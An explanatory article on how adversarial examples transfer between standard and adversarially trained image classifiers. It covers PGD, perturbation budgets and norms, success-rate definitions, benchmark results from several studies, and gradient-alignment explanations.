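# Transfer of adversarial examples between standard and adversarially trained image classifiers

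## What is a transfer attack, and what does adversarial training change?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. For image classifiers, the alteration, called a perturbation, is usually a faint pattern added to a photograph. For example, the network might label a photograph "bus" when a person still sees a dog. Researchers have known since about 2013 that neural networks can be fooled this way, and that a perturbation built to fool one network often fools others. An attacker can therefore prepare a perturbation on a network downloaded from the internet and use it against a private system they can't inspect.

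The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on perturbed images instead of clean ones. This makes the network harder to fool directly, and it also affects how well perturbations made for one network fool another. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, one with adversarial training and one without. With small perturbations, attacks transferred weakly in both directions.

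### How an attacker builds a perturbation

The source model, which many papers call the surrogate, is the network whose internals the attacker uses to build the perturbation. The target model, or victim, is the network on which the attacker tries the finished perturbation. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and gradients, so source and target are the same network. In a transfer attack, the attacker works on a separate source and has no access to the target's weights. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, add the usual strict condition that the attacker sends the target no queries while building the perturbation. Attacks that send queries and use the returned labels or confidence scores to adjust the perturbation belong to a separate branch of the literature.

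An untargeted attack succeeds if the target network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, which is much harder to transfer between networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built perturbations on a standard ResNet-50 (one trained only on unperturbed images) and tested them on three other standard networks. A basic untargeted attack succeeded on 6.2% of images on average, while the targeted version, with the same limit on perturbation size, succeeded on none. The best specialised attack in the comparison succeeded on 71.9% when untargeted and 11.7% when targeted, so a low targeted rate does not rule out a high untargeted rate between the same networks.

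That basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and most transfer attacks are variations on it. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, and θ is the source network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value in the image, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each colour value moves by the same step size α. Finally, the projection Π pulls back any value that has moved further from the original image than the attacker's limit, ε.

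Suppose a colour value starts at 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 4 and α = 1. Each step moves it up or down by one, and it always stays between 116 and 124. Many implementations start from a random point inside the allowed region. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and takes steps that lower the loss. A single step with α = ε gives the older fast gradient sign method.

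The attacker uses only the source model in this loop, raising its loss and hoping that the target's loss rises too. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred attacks that try to make this more likely in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Some carry momentum from one step to the next, for instance, and others randomly transform the image before each gradient calculation.

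### What adversarial training optimises

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with a nested problem, which remains the standard statement of adversarial training:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations that the defence should withstand, also known as the threat model, and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is a white-box attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the network's loss on a given image. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, keeping the original label. Training alternates between the two steps, so each update uses new perturbations that exploit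 the network's current weaknesses.

If the outer step could drive the inner maximum close to zero for every image, no permitted perturbation would work. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it. Mądry and colleagues argued that the approximation is good. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no rare, much higher values. This is evidence about attacks that follow gradients, but it does not prove that no stronger perturbation exists.

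On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they ran seven PGD steps of size 2 for every training image, with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack with the same limit. In this literature, "robust" therefore means that a network resists perturbations better than a standard one does. A robust network can still misclassify more than half of its test images when the attacker has its weights, and it is usually less accurate than a standard network on clean images.

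Variants that need less computation approximate the inner step more crudely, some with a single gradient step. Awad and colleagues used free adversarial training, which processes each batch of images several times and uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights.

### Two budgets and two ways of measuring size

The limit ε applies in both training and testing. The training budget is the largest perturbation allowed in the inner step of adversarial training, and the attack budget is the largest perturbation allowed when someone later tests the finished network. The two can differ, and Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at budgets other than the training value. Accuracy at smaller attack budgets was the same as at the training budget or better. For their network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack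 budget exceeded the training budget.

The attack budget is sometimes much larger than the training budget. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks at 2/255 (2 on the 0–255 colour scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and ran their main transfer tests at 16/255, eight times as much. Wang, Ge and colleagues also attack at 16/255, long the custom in transfer research. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, use 4/255, the public leaderboard RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also prefer 4/255, arguing that a perturbation at 16/255 may damage the picture enough to cause errors in many networks, whether or not they share any specific weakness.

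Networks are also described as slightly or strongly robust, depending on the perturbation budget used in training. There is no agreed threshold between the two, so the terms mean little unless the budget's size and norm are given.

The norm is the rule for measuring a perturbation's size. Under the L-infinity norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value. An L-infinity ball of radius 4/255 around an image contains every image whose colour values are all within 4/255 of the original. Under the L2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. An L2 ball limits the change to the image as a whole, so the attacker can spread it across the image or concentrate it in one area. Most work on transfer uses one of these two norms.

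L2 perturbation sizes look much larger than L-infinity ones because the L2 norm adds up changes over the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. If each changes by ε, the L2 norm is ε times the square root of 150,528, or about 388ε. An L-infinity perturbation of 16/255 can therefore have an L2 norm of about 24, and one of 4/255 about 6. An L2 budget of 3 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by only about 2/255. With the same budget, an attacker could instead change nine colour values from zero to full brightness and leave the rest alone.

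These figures are upper limits, and they do not make the two threat models equivalent. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) pointed out that the L-infinity ball fills only a tiny part of the smallest L2 ball that contains it. Matching the balls by volume, using a formula from *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020), roughly halves the L2 radius, to about 12 for 16/255 and 3 for 4/255. The 2020 paper also proves that, even with the volumes matched, the share of the L-infinity ball inside the L2 ball shrinks towards zero as the number of colour values grows. The conversion can show when one study's attack budget is several times another's, but it is too rough to settle small differences.

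### Four pairings, and how to score them

The source and target networks in a transfer attack can each be standard or robust, which gives four pairings. Researchers first noticed transfer in the standard-to-standard case, which serves as the baseline. Standard-to-robust attacks test how well adversarial training defends against outsiders who have only standard networks. In robust-to-standard attacks, the target has no defence, so if the attack fails, the cause must be the kind of perturbation the robust source produces. Robust-to-robust attacks show whether separately trained defences share weaknesses.

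The source model determines the direction of the perturbation, and the target model determines how large a perturbation in that direction must be to cause an error. Swapping the two models changes both factors, so a clean comparison changes only the source or only the target. Djilani and colleagues, for example, ran most of their attacks from a standard and a robust version of the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2, against the same targets.

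Studies score the result in three ways. Target accuracy is the share of perturbed images that the target still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The drop in accuracy is the target's accuracy on clean images minus that figure. Attack success rate is the measure whose definition varies most. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every perturbed image that the target gets wrong. Djilani and colleagues count images on which the prediction changes, right or wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues first discard any image that one of the compared systems already misclassifies, then count errors on the rest. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had done the same with 5,000 images.

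An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 100 clean images, the standard target classifies 90 correctly and the robust target classifies 60 correctly. The attack turns 20 of the standard target's correct answers into errors, and 6 of the robust target's. It also moves some images from one wrong label to another, 2 on the standard target and 10 on the robust one.

| Measure | Standard target | Robust target |
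|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy under attack | 70% | 54% |
| All errors, as a share of all images | 30% | 46% |
| Changed predictions, as a share of all images | 22% | 16% |
| Drop in accuracy | 20 points | 6 points |
| New errors, as a share of initially correct images | 22% | 10% |

The robust target is weaker by the measures in the first two rows but stronger by those in the other rows. The order reverses because the attack did not cause most of the robust target's 46 errors.

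Published figures show the same effect. Mądry and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy against PGD perturbations built on a standard copy of itself. Counting all errors would give the attack a success rate of 14%, but the network already misclassified 12.7% of clean images, so the attack lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, the reported success rate against the adversarially trained target is 39.7% for a plain iterative attack and 41.9% for a much better one. Against Swin, a standard network, the same change of attack raises the rate from 15.7% to 53.5%. A success rate that barely changes with the strength of the attack probably consists mostly of errors the network would make anyway.

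Awad and colleagues report target accuracy for all four pairings, along with each target's clean accuracy, so the other measures can be calculated. They use a momentum attack at 16/255, and the robust networks were trained with a budget of 2/255.

| Source → target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop | Drop as share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 points | 58% |
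| Standard → robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 points | 25% |
| Robust → standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 points | 66% |
| Robust → robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 points | 80% |

Adversarial examples transfer least well from standard sources to robust targets on every measure. Which pairing transfers best depends on the measure. Judged by target accuracy, robust sources do twice as much damage to robust targets as to standard ones, a gap the paper highlights. Measured in accuracy points lost, the damage is equal. As a share of each target's accuracy before the attack, robust targets again lose more, but by a smaller margin.

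Testing only on images that every network classifies correctly removes the problem but favours easy images. Two other conventions can also change the reported transfer rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if the image fools both the source and the target, which lowers the rates for robust sources. PGD at 4/255 fooled the standard ResNet-50 of Wang, Zheng and colleagues on every image but their robust one on only 32.2%, so under this definition no transfer rate from that robust source could exceed 32.2%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the target's white-box rate. A transfer rate of 6% then stays at 6% for a target that white-box attacks always fool, but becomes 50% for one that they fool on 12% of images.

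## How often do attacks built on standard models fool adversarially trained ones?

Attacks built on standard models rarely fool adversarially trained ones, as long as the attack budget is close to the one used in the target's training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the best transfer attack changes a standard network's prediction on about 90% of images but a robust network's on only about 3%. Attackers who have the robust network's weights fool it far more often with the same budget, so perturbations that fool it do exist, but attacks built on standard models rarely find them.

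### The first measurements

In their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues trained a simple and a wide version of the same network on CIFAR-10, each with ordinary training and with PGD training that allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. They then used seven-step PGD with the same limit to build adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another that had started from different random weights. The table shows the second network's accuracy on these examples.

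| Target | Clean images | Simple standard source | Wide standard source | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, standard | 92.7% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Simple, robust | 79.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% | 47.1% |
| Wide, robust | 87.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 50.0% |

Perturbations from the simple standard network cut the wide standard network's accuracy from 95.2% to 10.9%. The same perturbations cost the wide robust network less than one point. Even the wide standard source cost it only 1.3 points, while a white-box attack of the same size and length cost it 37.3. (One entry is odd: in the second row, a transfer attack did better than the white-box attack. The robust rows show nothing similar.)

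The evidence from MNIST is less direct because the paper doesn't specify whether the model used to build the transferred attacks had ordinary training. Training and attacks both used a budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The robust network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack. Attacks built on a different architecture left its accuracy between 95.4% and 96.4%.

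The CIFAR-10 experiments also show that the type of adversarial training matters. Mądry and colleagues trained a third set of networks on perturbations from the single-step fast gradient sign method instead of PGD. The wide one was 90.3% accurate on clean images, but PGD perturbations built on a wide standard network reduced its accuracy to 56.5%, and white-box PGD reduced it to zero.

The white-box single-step attack overstated this network's robustness. Accuracy under that attack was 95.1%, higher than on clean images, but it was 53.7% when the same attack was built on a standard network. This is a symptom of gradient masking, in which a network's own gradients mislead attackers although the network remains easy to fool. Against the PGD-trained network, the white-box single-step attack was stronger than the transferred one, as is normal, with accuracies of 56.1% and 85.6% respectively.

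### Ten transfer attacks on ImageNet

Researchers have since developed much stronger transfer attacks than plain PGD, but they have mostly tested them on undefended networks or weak defences. Djilani and colleagues tested whether the newer attacks could also fool adversarially trained networks. They generated the adversarial examples on a WideResNet-50-2 with standard training. Their first two targets were a standard ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2020. Because the two targets have the same architecture, architecture can't explain any difference in how often the attacks fool them.

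The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 4/255 and usually ten steps. The test set was the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses. The success rate includes every changed prediction, so the share of images that went from right to wrong is no higher than the success rate.

Djilani and colleagues then repeated the attacks on more defences from the RobustBench leaderboard. These included four large networks from Liu and colleagues, who combined adversarial training with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. The last column below gives the range across those four.

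| Attack | What it adds to the basic method | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Four large robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Momentum between steps | 57.8% | 1.7% | 0.4–0.6% |
| DI-FGSM | Random resizing and padding | 71.3% | 2.2% | 0.6–0.9% |
| TI-FGSM | Smoothed gradients | 43.6% | 2.8% | 0.8–1.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradient corrections from nearby points | 66.8% | 1.9% | 0.4–0.7% |
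| VNI-FGSM | The same corrections, with a look-ahead step | 68.0% | 1.7% | 0.5–0.7% |
| Admix | Other images mixed into the input | 77.9% | 2.7% | 0.7–1.0% |
| SGM | More weight on gradients through skip connections | Not tested | 1.6% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Ghost | Random changes to the source's skip connections | 64.5% | 1.7% | 0.5–0.6% |
| LGV | Many retrained variants of the source | 90.1% | 2.9% | 0.9–1.1% |
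| UAP | A single perturbation for all images | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

LGV (large geometric vicinity) was the strongest of these attacks on both ResNet-50s. It trains the source for five more epochs at a high learning rate, saves 40 sets of weights, and uses the resulting networks together as the source. Its success rate was 32 points higher than that of the simpler momentum attack on the standard target, but only 1.2 points higher on the robust one. TI-FGSM was the second-weakest attack on the standard ResNet-50 and the second-strongest on the robust one, so how attacks rank on standard targets is a poor guide to how they rank on robust ones.

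The paper has some inconsistencies. Elsewhere it gives 1.3% for LGV on the robust ResNet-50 and 99.95% for Admix on the standard one. It also states that the SGM code does not support the WideResNet source, but does not specify which source produced the SGM figures for robust targets. The overall result still holds, because the gap between the two targets is very large in every version.

The gap persists with a different source model. LGV attacks built on a standard WideResNet-101-2 fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 87.4% of images. The nine transfer attacks that Djilani and colleagues ran from this source fooled a robust ResNet-18 on 0.8% to 2.2% of images. In their introduction, they attribute LGV's fall from 87.39% to 2.17% to the defence, but those two targets differ in architecture as well as training. The fall from 90.1% to 2.9% between the two ResNet-50s is a better comparison.

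### What white-box attacks find within the same budget

The robust networks still have weaknesses at 4/255 that the transfer attacks rarely exploit. Djilani and colleagues use AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks behind the RobustBench rankings, as their white-box test. At the same budget, it succeeded on 43.84% of images against the robust ResNet-50, compared with 1.0% to 2.9% for the ten transfer attacks. On the four large networks, it succeeded on 26% to 28%, while no transfer attack exceeded 1.2%. AutoAttack may miss some perturbations that would work, so its success rates are lower bounds on the share of images for which one exists.

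Adversarial training removes many weaknesses, since AutoAttack fails on more than half of the images, but this explains only part of the fall in transfer. PGD at 4/255 fooled the standard ResNet-50 of Wang, Zheng and colleagues on every image, so LGV's 90% success rate on a similar network means that it found a working perturbation for about nine in ten of the images that had one. At the same proportion, LGV would fool the robust ResNet-50 on about 39% of images. Its actual success rate was 2.9%, or about 7% of AutoAttack's. This is a rough comparison between separate experiments, but the difference is far too large for the smaller number of weaknesses alone to explain.

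A low transfer rate from a standard source is therefore weak evidence that a network would withstand an attacker who has its weights. For example, AutoAttack fooled Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-18 50.5% of the time and their robust ResNet-50 43.8% of the time, yet all ten transfer attacks succeeded less often on the ResNet-18. Djilani and colleagues studied a wider range of defences and found that networks that resist AutoAttack better also tend to resist black-box attacks better, but the relationship disappears among the strongest few. One exception was an ensemble that includes a standard network.

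Attacks that query the target give more evidence that usable perturbations exist. Square Attack, which needs no source model, changes square patches of the image at random and uses the target's confidence scores to decide which changes to keep. With up to 1,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 16.1% of images against the robust ResNet-50, more than five times LGV's rate. SignFlip, which receives only the predicted label, succeeded on 4.3%.

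Two other attacks combine queries with standard source models, and they did little better than pure transfer:

- BASES combines ten standard networks and uses the target's responses to adjust how much weight each one gets. It succeeded on 81.1% of images against the standard ResNet-50 and 2.8% against the robust one.
- TREMBA trains a perturbation generator on four standard networks, then uses queries to search among the generator's outputs. Its success rates were 89.6% and 3.6%.

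Quadrupling the computation left BASES at 2.6% and raised TREMBA only to 5.2%. BASES can try many weightings of ten source networks, so if the problem were an unlucky choice of standard source, some weightings should have worked much better. Square Attack, which does not depend on standard networks for its search directions, was by far the most successful of the four.

### Larger budgets and longer attacks

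Djilani and colleagues repeated the transfer attacks at 8/255 and 16/255, with five times as many steps at 16/255. The table gives the range of success rates across nine of the attacks. It leaves out SGM, for which the paper has no results on the standard ResNet-50. The first row differs slightly from the earlier figures because the paper reports these results separately.

| Attack budget | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
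|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 8.9–90.1% | 1.0–2.5% |
| 8/255 | 25.7–98.1% | 2.4–5.3% |
| 16/255 | 70.8–99.7% | 9.9–15.6% |
| 16/255, five times as many steps | 72.4–99.97% | 10.0–18.7% |

Extra steps raised the success rate against the robust target by at most about three points. Quadrupling the perturbation budget had a larger effect, raising the momentum attack's success rate from 1.5% to 10.5%, still far below its 88.8% on the standard network. Attacks on the four large networks succeeded less often, with rates between 2.3% and 7.5% at 16/255.

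Some of the increase may come from general damage to the image rather than from weaknesses that the source and target share. At 16/255, the UAP attack, which adds the same pattern to every image, changed 9.9% of the robust ResNet-50's predictions. The momentum attack, which calculates a separate perturbation for each image, changed 10.5%, so tailoring the perturbation added almost nothing. By contrast, at 4/255 on the standard target, the momentum attack succeeded more than six times as often as UAP. Random noise of the same size would be a better control, but the paper doesn't include it.

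The largest attacks, at 16/255, may be two or four times the size the networks trained against. Djilani and colleagues don't list a training budget for each network. They describe the defences as designed against attacks at 8/255, but also give 4/255 as RobustBench's budget for ImageNet.

### Targeted attacks

The results so far are for untargeted attacks, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested targeted ones in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class, and assigned each a random wrong label. They attacked a ResNet-50 for 300 steps at 16/255, with a method that combines momentum, random image transformations and smoothed gradients.

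With a standard source, this attack worked reasonably well on eight standard convolutional networks, producing the chosen label on 15.3% to 77.9% of images, depending on the network. But Springer and colleagues report that the perturbations did not transfer to networks adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3. Success increased substantially only when they made the source more robust.

The attacks failed even though they could use much larger perturbations than the targets had been trained against. At the attack budget of 16/255, a perturbation's L2 norm can reach about 24, eight times the training budget.

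Targeted transfer can also fail because the two models differ in architecture or training task. The same attack succeeded on only 3.9% of images against a standard vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from ResNet-50's, and on 0.4% against CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Neither network was adversarially trained. The untargeted comparison between two ResNet-50s is therefore better evidence for the effect of adversarial training itself.

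### Results from other benchmarks

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) similarly found, in a broader set of experiments, that adversarial examples transfer better between networks with the same training strategy, whether standard or adversarial. The benchmark covers 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, with 14,950 evaluations in total. Djilani and colleagues found the same tendency with newer defences. They also found that the gradients of two robust networks agree more closely than those of a robust and a standard network.

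Wang, Ge and colleagues report success rates of about 40% against an adversarially trained target. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because the network probably makes most of those errors on clean images too.

Awad and colleagues' 2025 results are a more serious exception. Their momentum attack, built on a standard source, made the robust target misclassify a quarter of the images it had classified correctly. Djilani and colleagues' momentum attack, also at 16/255, changed only 10.5% of the robust ResNet-50's predictions, and not all of those changes were new errors. A likely reason for the difference is that Awad and colleagues trained their robust model against perturbations of at most 2/255, an eighth of the limit they used in the attack. Their use of free adversarial training may also have contributed. Because the two studies used different networks, we can't tell from their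 results how much each factor mattered.

Earlier research also suggests that the size of the perturbations used in training matters. In a 2017 study that Djilani and colleagues summarise, Papernot and colleagues varied perturbation size in both training and attack. Training with small perturbations produced gradient masking, and a black-box attack overcame the defence by doubling the size of its own perturbations. Training with larger perturbations gave better protection.

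## Why do these attacks fail?

Attacks computed on a standard model fail against a robust model for two reasons. A perturbation of a given size raises the robust model's loss less than it would raise a standard model's, and the direction that raises the standard model's loss fastest is poorly suited to raising the robust model's.

### How much a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much a perturbation built on one model raises the loss of another, the target. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by roughly the inner product δ · g, where g is the gradient of that loss at the original image. This inner product is the change in each colour value times the target's gradient for that value, summed over all the values.

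The attacker knows s but not g. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best single step is therefore to move a distance ε along s, which gives:

gain in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖₂ × cos(s, g)

Here ‖g‖₂ is the length of the target's gradient. The last factor, known as gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The length of the source's gradient cancels out. In a white-box attack the source is the target, so the cosine is 1 and the gain is ε‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that the transferred attack achieves.

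Under an L-infinity budget, the best step moves every colour value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the source's gradient:

gain in the target's loss ≈ ε × ( sign(s) · g )

The white-box gain is now ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. In a transfer attack, colour values where the two gradients have the same sign add to the gain, and the others subtract from it. If the signs agree on colour values that make up 55% of that sum, the transfer attack's gain is 55% minus 45%, or 10%, of the white-box gain.

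The two effects multiply, so a moderate difference in each can turn an attack that nearly always works into one that nearly always fails. For example, suppose a white-box attack needs an L2 budget of 0.2 to fool a standard target and 2 to fool a robust one. If the source's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with both targets' gradients, a transfer attack needs ten times the budget, or 2 for the standard target and 20 for the robust one. With a budget of 3, white-box attacks fool both targets but the transfer attack fools only the standard one. A low success rate against robust targets alone therefore does not show that their gradients are unusually far from the source's.

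A cosine of 0.1 is much larger than the cosine of about 0.003 that two random directions typically have in an image with 150,528 colour values.

These formulas describe a single small step, but most attacks take many steps and recalculate the gradient each time. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can also hold for larger perturbations if the model's function has little curvature. The approximation fails under gradient masking. Against Mądry and colleagues' network trained on single-step attacks, a transfer attack did better than a white-box one, which is impossible under the formulas. That network's gradient at the original image poorly predicted its loss further away.

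### Flatter targets

Adversarial training should make the target's gradient smaller. It minimises the highest loss within an L-infinity budget ε, which to first order is roughly the loss on the clean image plus ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This is similar to ordinary training with a penalty on large gradients, and a bigger training budget makes the penalty heavier.

Demontis and colleagues tested the effect of gradient size in models trained without adversarial examples. They varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned function simple. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of five kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and small neural networks, to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. In all five, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under a white-box attack with an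 L2 budget of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The main findings were the same for Android malware detectors, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app.

Gradient size is only informative when comparing models of the same kind. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by ten changes its gradients without changing its predicted classes. A model's vulnerability depends on the size of its gradient relative to how much the loss must rise to cause an error.

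In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) warn that small gradients can also give a false sense of security against simple attacks. They recommend that researchers report gradient size alongside attack results.

### Gradients that point in different directions

A flatter target reduces the gain from white-box and transfer attacks by the same factor, so flatness alone can't explain why a white-box attack succeeds where a transfer attack of the same size fails. Djilani and colleagues fooled the robust ResNet-50 about 15 times as often with AutoAttack as with the best transfer attack. The transferred perturbations must therefore have pointed in less effective directions.

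Differences in architecture do not explain why these attacks fail. Djilani and colleagues also attacked a robust WideResNet-50-2, which has the same architecture as their standard source model. AutoAttack succeeded on 42.9% of images, while the transfer attacks succeeded on 0.9% to 2.8%. AutoAttack searches harder than a ten-step transfer attack, but Mądry and colleagues found a similarly large gap on CIFAR-10 when a direct attack and a transfer attack used the same number of steps.

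#### Evidence from models without adversarial training

Demontis and colleagues measured alignment as the cosine between source and target gradients on unmodified images of 8s and 9s. Pairs with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations. The cosine also correlated with the transfer attack's error rate divided by the white-box error rate, as the L2 formula predicts, and both correlations were statistically significant. They stress that alignment is only a relative measure, because the attack's result also depends on the size of the target's gradient.

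Adam and colleagues changed the alignment directly instead of only measuring its correlation with transfer. They trained pairs of networks together with a penalty that made their gradients less similar, and report that this significantly reduced transfer between them. They used gradients of the output for the correct class, not of the loss, but the reasoning is the same. If two networks' gradients are at right angles, a small step along one network's gradient has no first-order effect on the other network.

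Poor alignment between the gradients of a standard and a robust network makes following the standard network's gradient a bad way to find a perturbation that fools both, but an attacker who has both networks may still find one. Adam and colleagues show that a step along the average of two perpendicular gradients lowers both networks' confidence, with half the effect of a direct attack on either. They conclude that the attacker needs to double the perturbation, but about 1.4 times the L2 size is enough when the gradients have equal length, because their average is shorter than either one. Some mixture of the two gradients will lower both networks' confidence unless the gradients point in opposite directions.

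Some of the misalignment may come from quirks of the individual source model. Demontis and colleagues measured how much a source's loss on an image varied when they retrained it on a different sample of data. The loss varied more for weakly regularised sources, and their perturbations transferred less well. LGV averages over many versions of the source, which should reduce this problem, but it improved on the momentum attack far less against the robust ResNet-50 than against the standard one. Most of the mismatch with the robust target must therefore come from something all the standard versions share.

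#### Evidence from robust networks

The most direct evidence comes from Djilani and colleagues. For every pair of source and target models in their study, they measured the cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, then averaged the results. The gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust sources than with those of standard sources, even when the robust source had a very different architecture and size from the target.

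Switching from a standard source to a robust one raised the Ghost attack's success rate on Swin-L, one of the large robust networks, from 0.5% to 8.2%. The target was the same, so its flatness could not have contributed to the increase. This is the clearest sign that standard sources give poor directions for attacking robust networks.

The averages are limited evidence because they describe only the start of the attack, before the perturbation has changed the image, and can hide large differences between images. The attacks also used L-infinity budgets, for which agreement between signs matters more directly than cosine similarity.

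#### Why transfer is better in one direction

Swapping source and target doesn't change the cosine, but transfer rates often differ sharply between the two directions. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, attacks from the robust network to the standard one reduced accuracy about three times as much as attacks in the other direction. Adam and colleagues attribute such asymmetry to gradient size. At equal alignment, the target with the larger gradient loses more accuracy, and standard networks should have larger gradients.

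For L-infinity attacks, including Awad and colleagues', the alignment can be asymmetric too. The attacker uses only the signs of the source's gradient components, while the sizes of the target's components determine how much each sign matters. The source's gradient can therefore have the right signs for the few colour values that most affect the target, even if the target's gradient does not have the right signs for those that most affect the source.

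### A worked example with 101 features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) introduces a classification problem simple enough to solve by hand. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. The remaining features are weak. Each is normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as the label.

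Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 times the label. The sign of any one of them matches the label only about 62% of the time. Their average is far more reliable because it has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1/√100 = 0.1, so its sign is wrong only if it lands at least three standard deviations from its mean. The standard classifier in this example uses the average and is 99.87% accurate, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

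An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.6 can shift every weak feature by 0.6 away from the label. Their average then has a mean of −0.3 times the label instead of 0.3, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on this average falls to 0.13%. The same budget can only shrink the strong feature from 1 to 0.4 in magnitude, so its sign doesn't change. The robust classifier in the example uses only this feature, so its accuracy stays at 95%.

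The table shows the target's accuracy for all four pairings, at budgets of 0.6 and 1.2. When the source and target are of the same type, they are separate classifiers that rely on the same features.

| Source → target | No attack | Budget 0.6 | Budget 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 99.87% | 0.13% | About 0% |
| Standard → robust | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Robust → standard | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
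| Robust → robust | 95% | 95% | 0% |

The standard classifier's gradient involves only the weak features and the robust classifier's involves only the strong one. The cosine between the gradients is therefore zero, and attacks fail in both directions however large the perturbation. Attacks between standard classifiers always transfer because any classifier given standard training on this problem relies on the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this shared reliance may be the origin of transfer in general.

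At a budget of 1.2, a white-box attack flips the strong feature and reduces the robust classifier's accuracy to zero. An attack from another robust classifier does the same. The perturbation from the standard classifier still has no effect, because it does not change the strong feature. Similarly, robust networks on ImageNet have weaknesses within the attack budget that attacks from standard networks rarely exploit.

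#### How training chooses between the features

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness extends beyond these two classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this problem, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.6. They also prove that training can produce both types. Ordinary training of a soft-margin support vector machine, a common linear method, gives over 99% accuracy on clean data and under 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. With 100 weak features, the proof requires their means to be at least 0.4 times the label, slightly more than in the example above.

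The training budget also affects whether adversarial training keeps the weak features. At a budget of 0.1, an attacker can only reduce the weak features' mean to 0.2, and the classifier that averages them is still 97.7% accurate. The strong feature is 95% accurate, so if adversarial training had to produce one of these two classifiers, it would produce the one that uses the weak features. Above a budget of about 0.14, it would produce the one that uses the strong feature.

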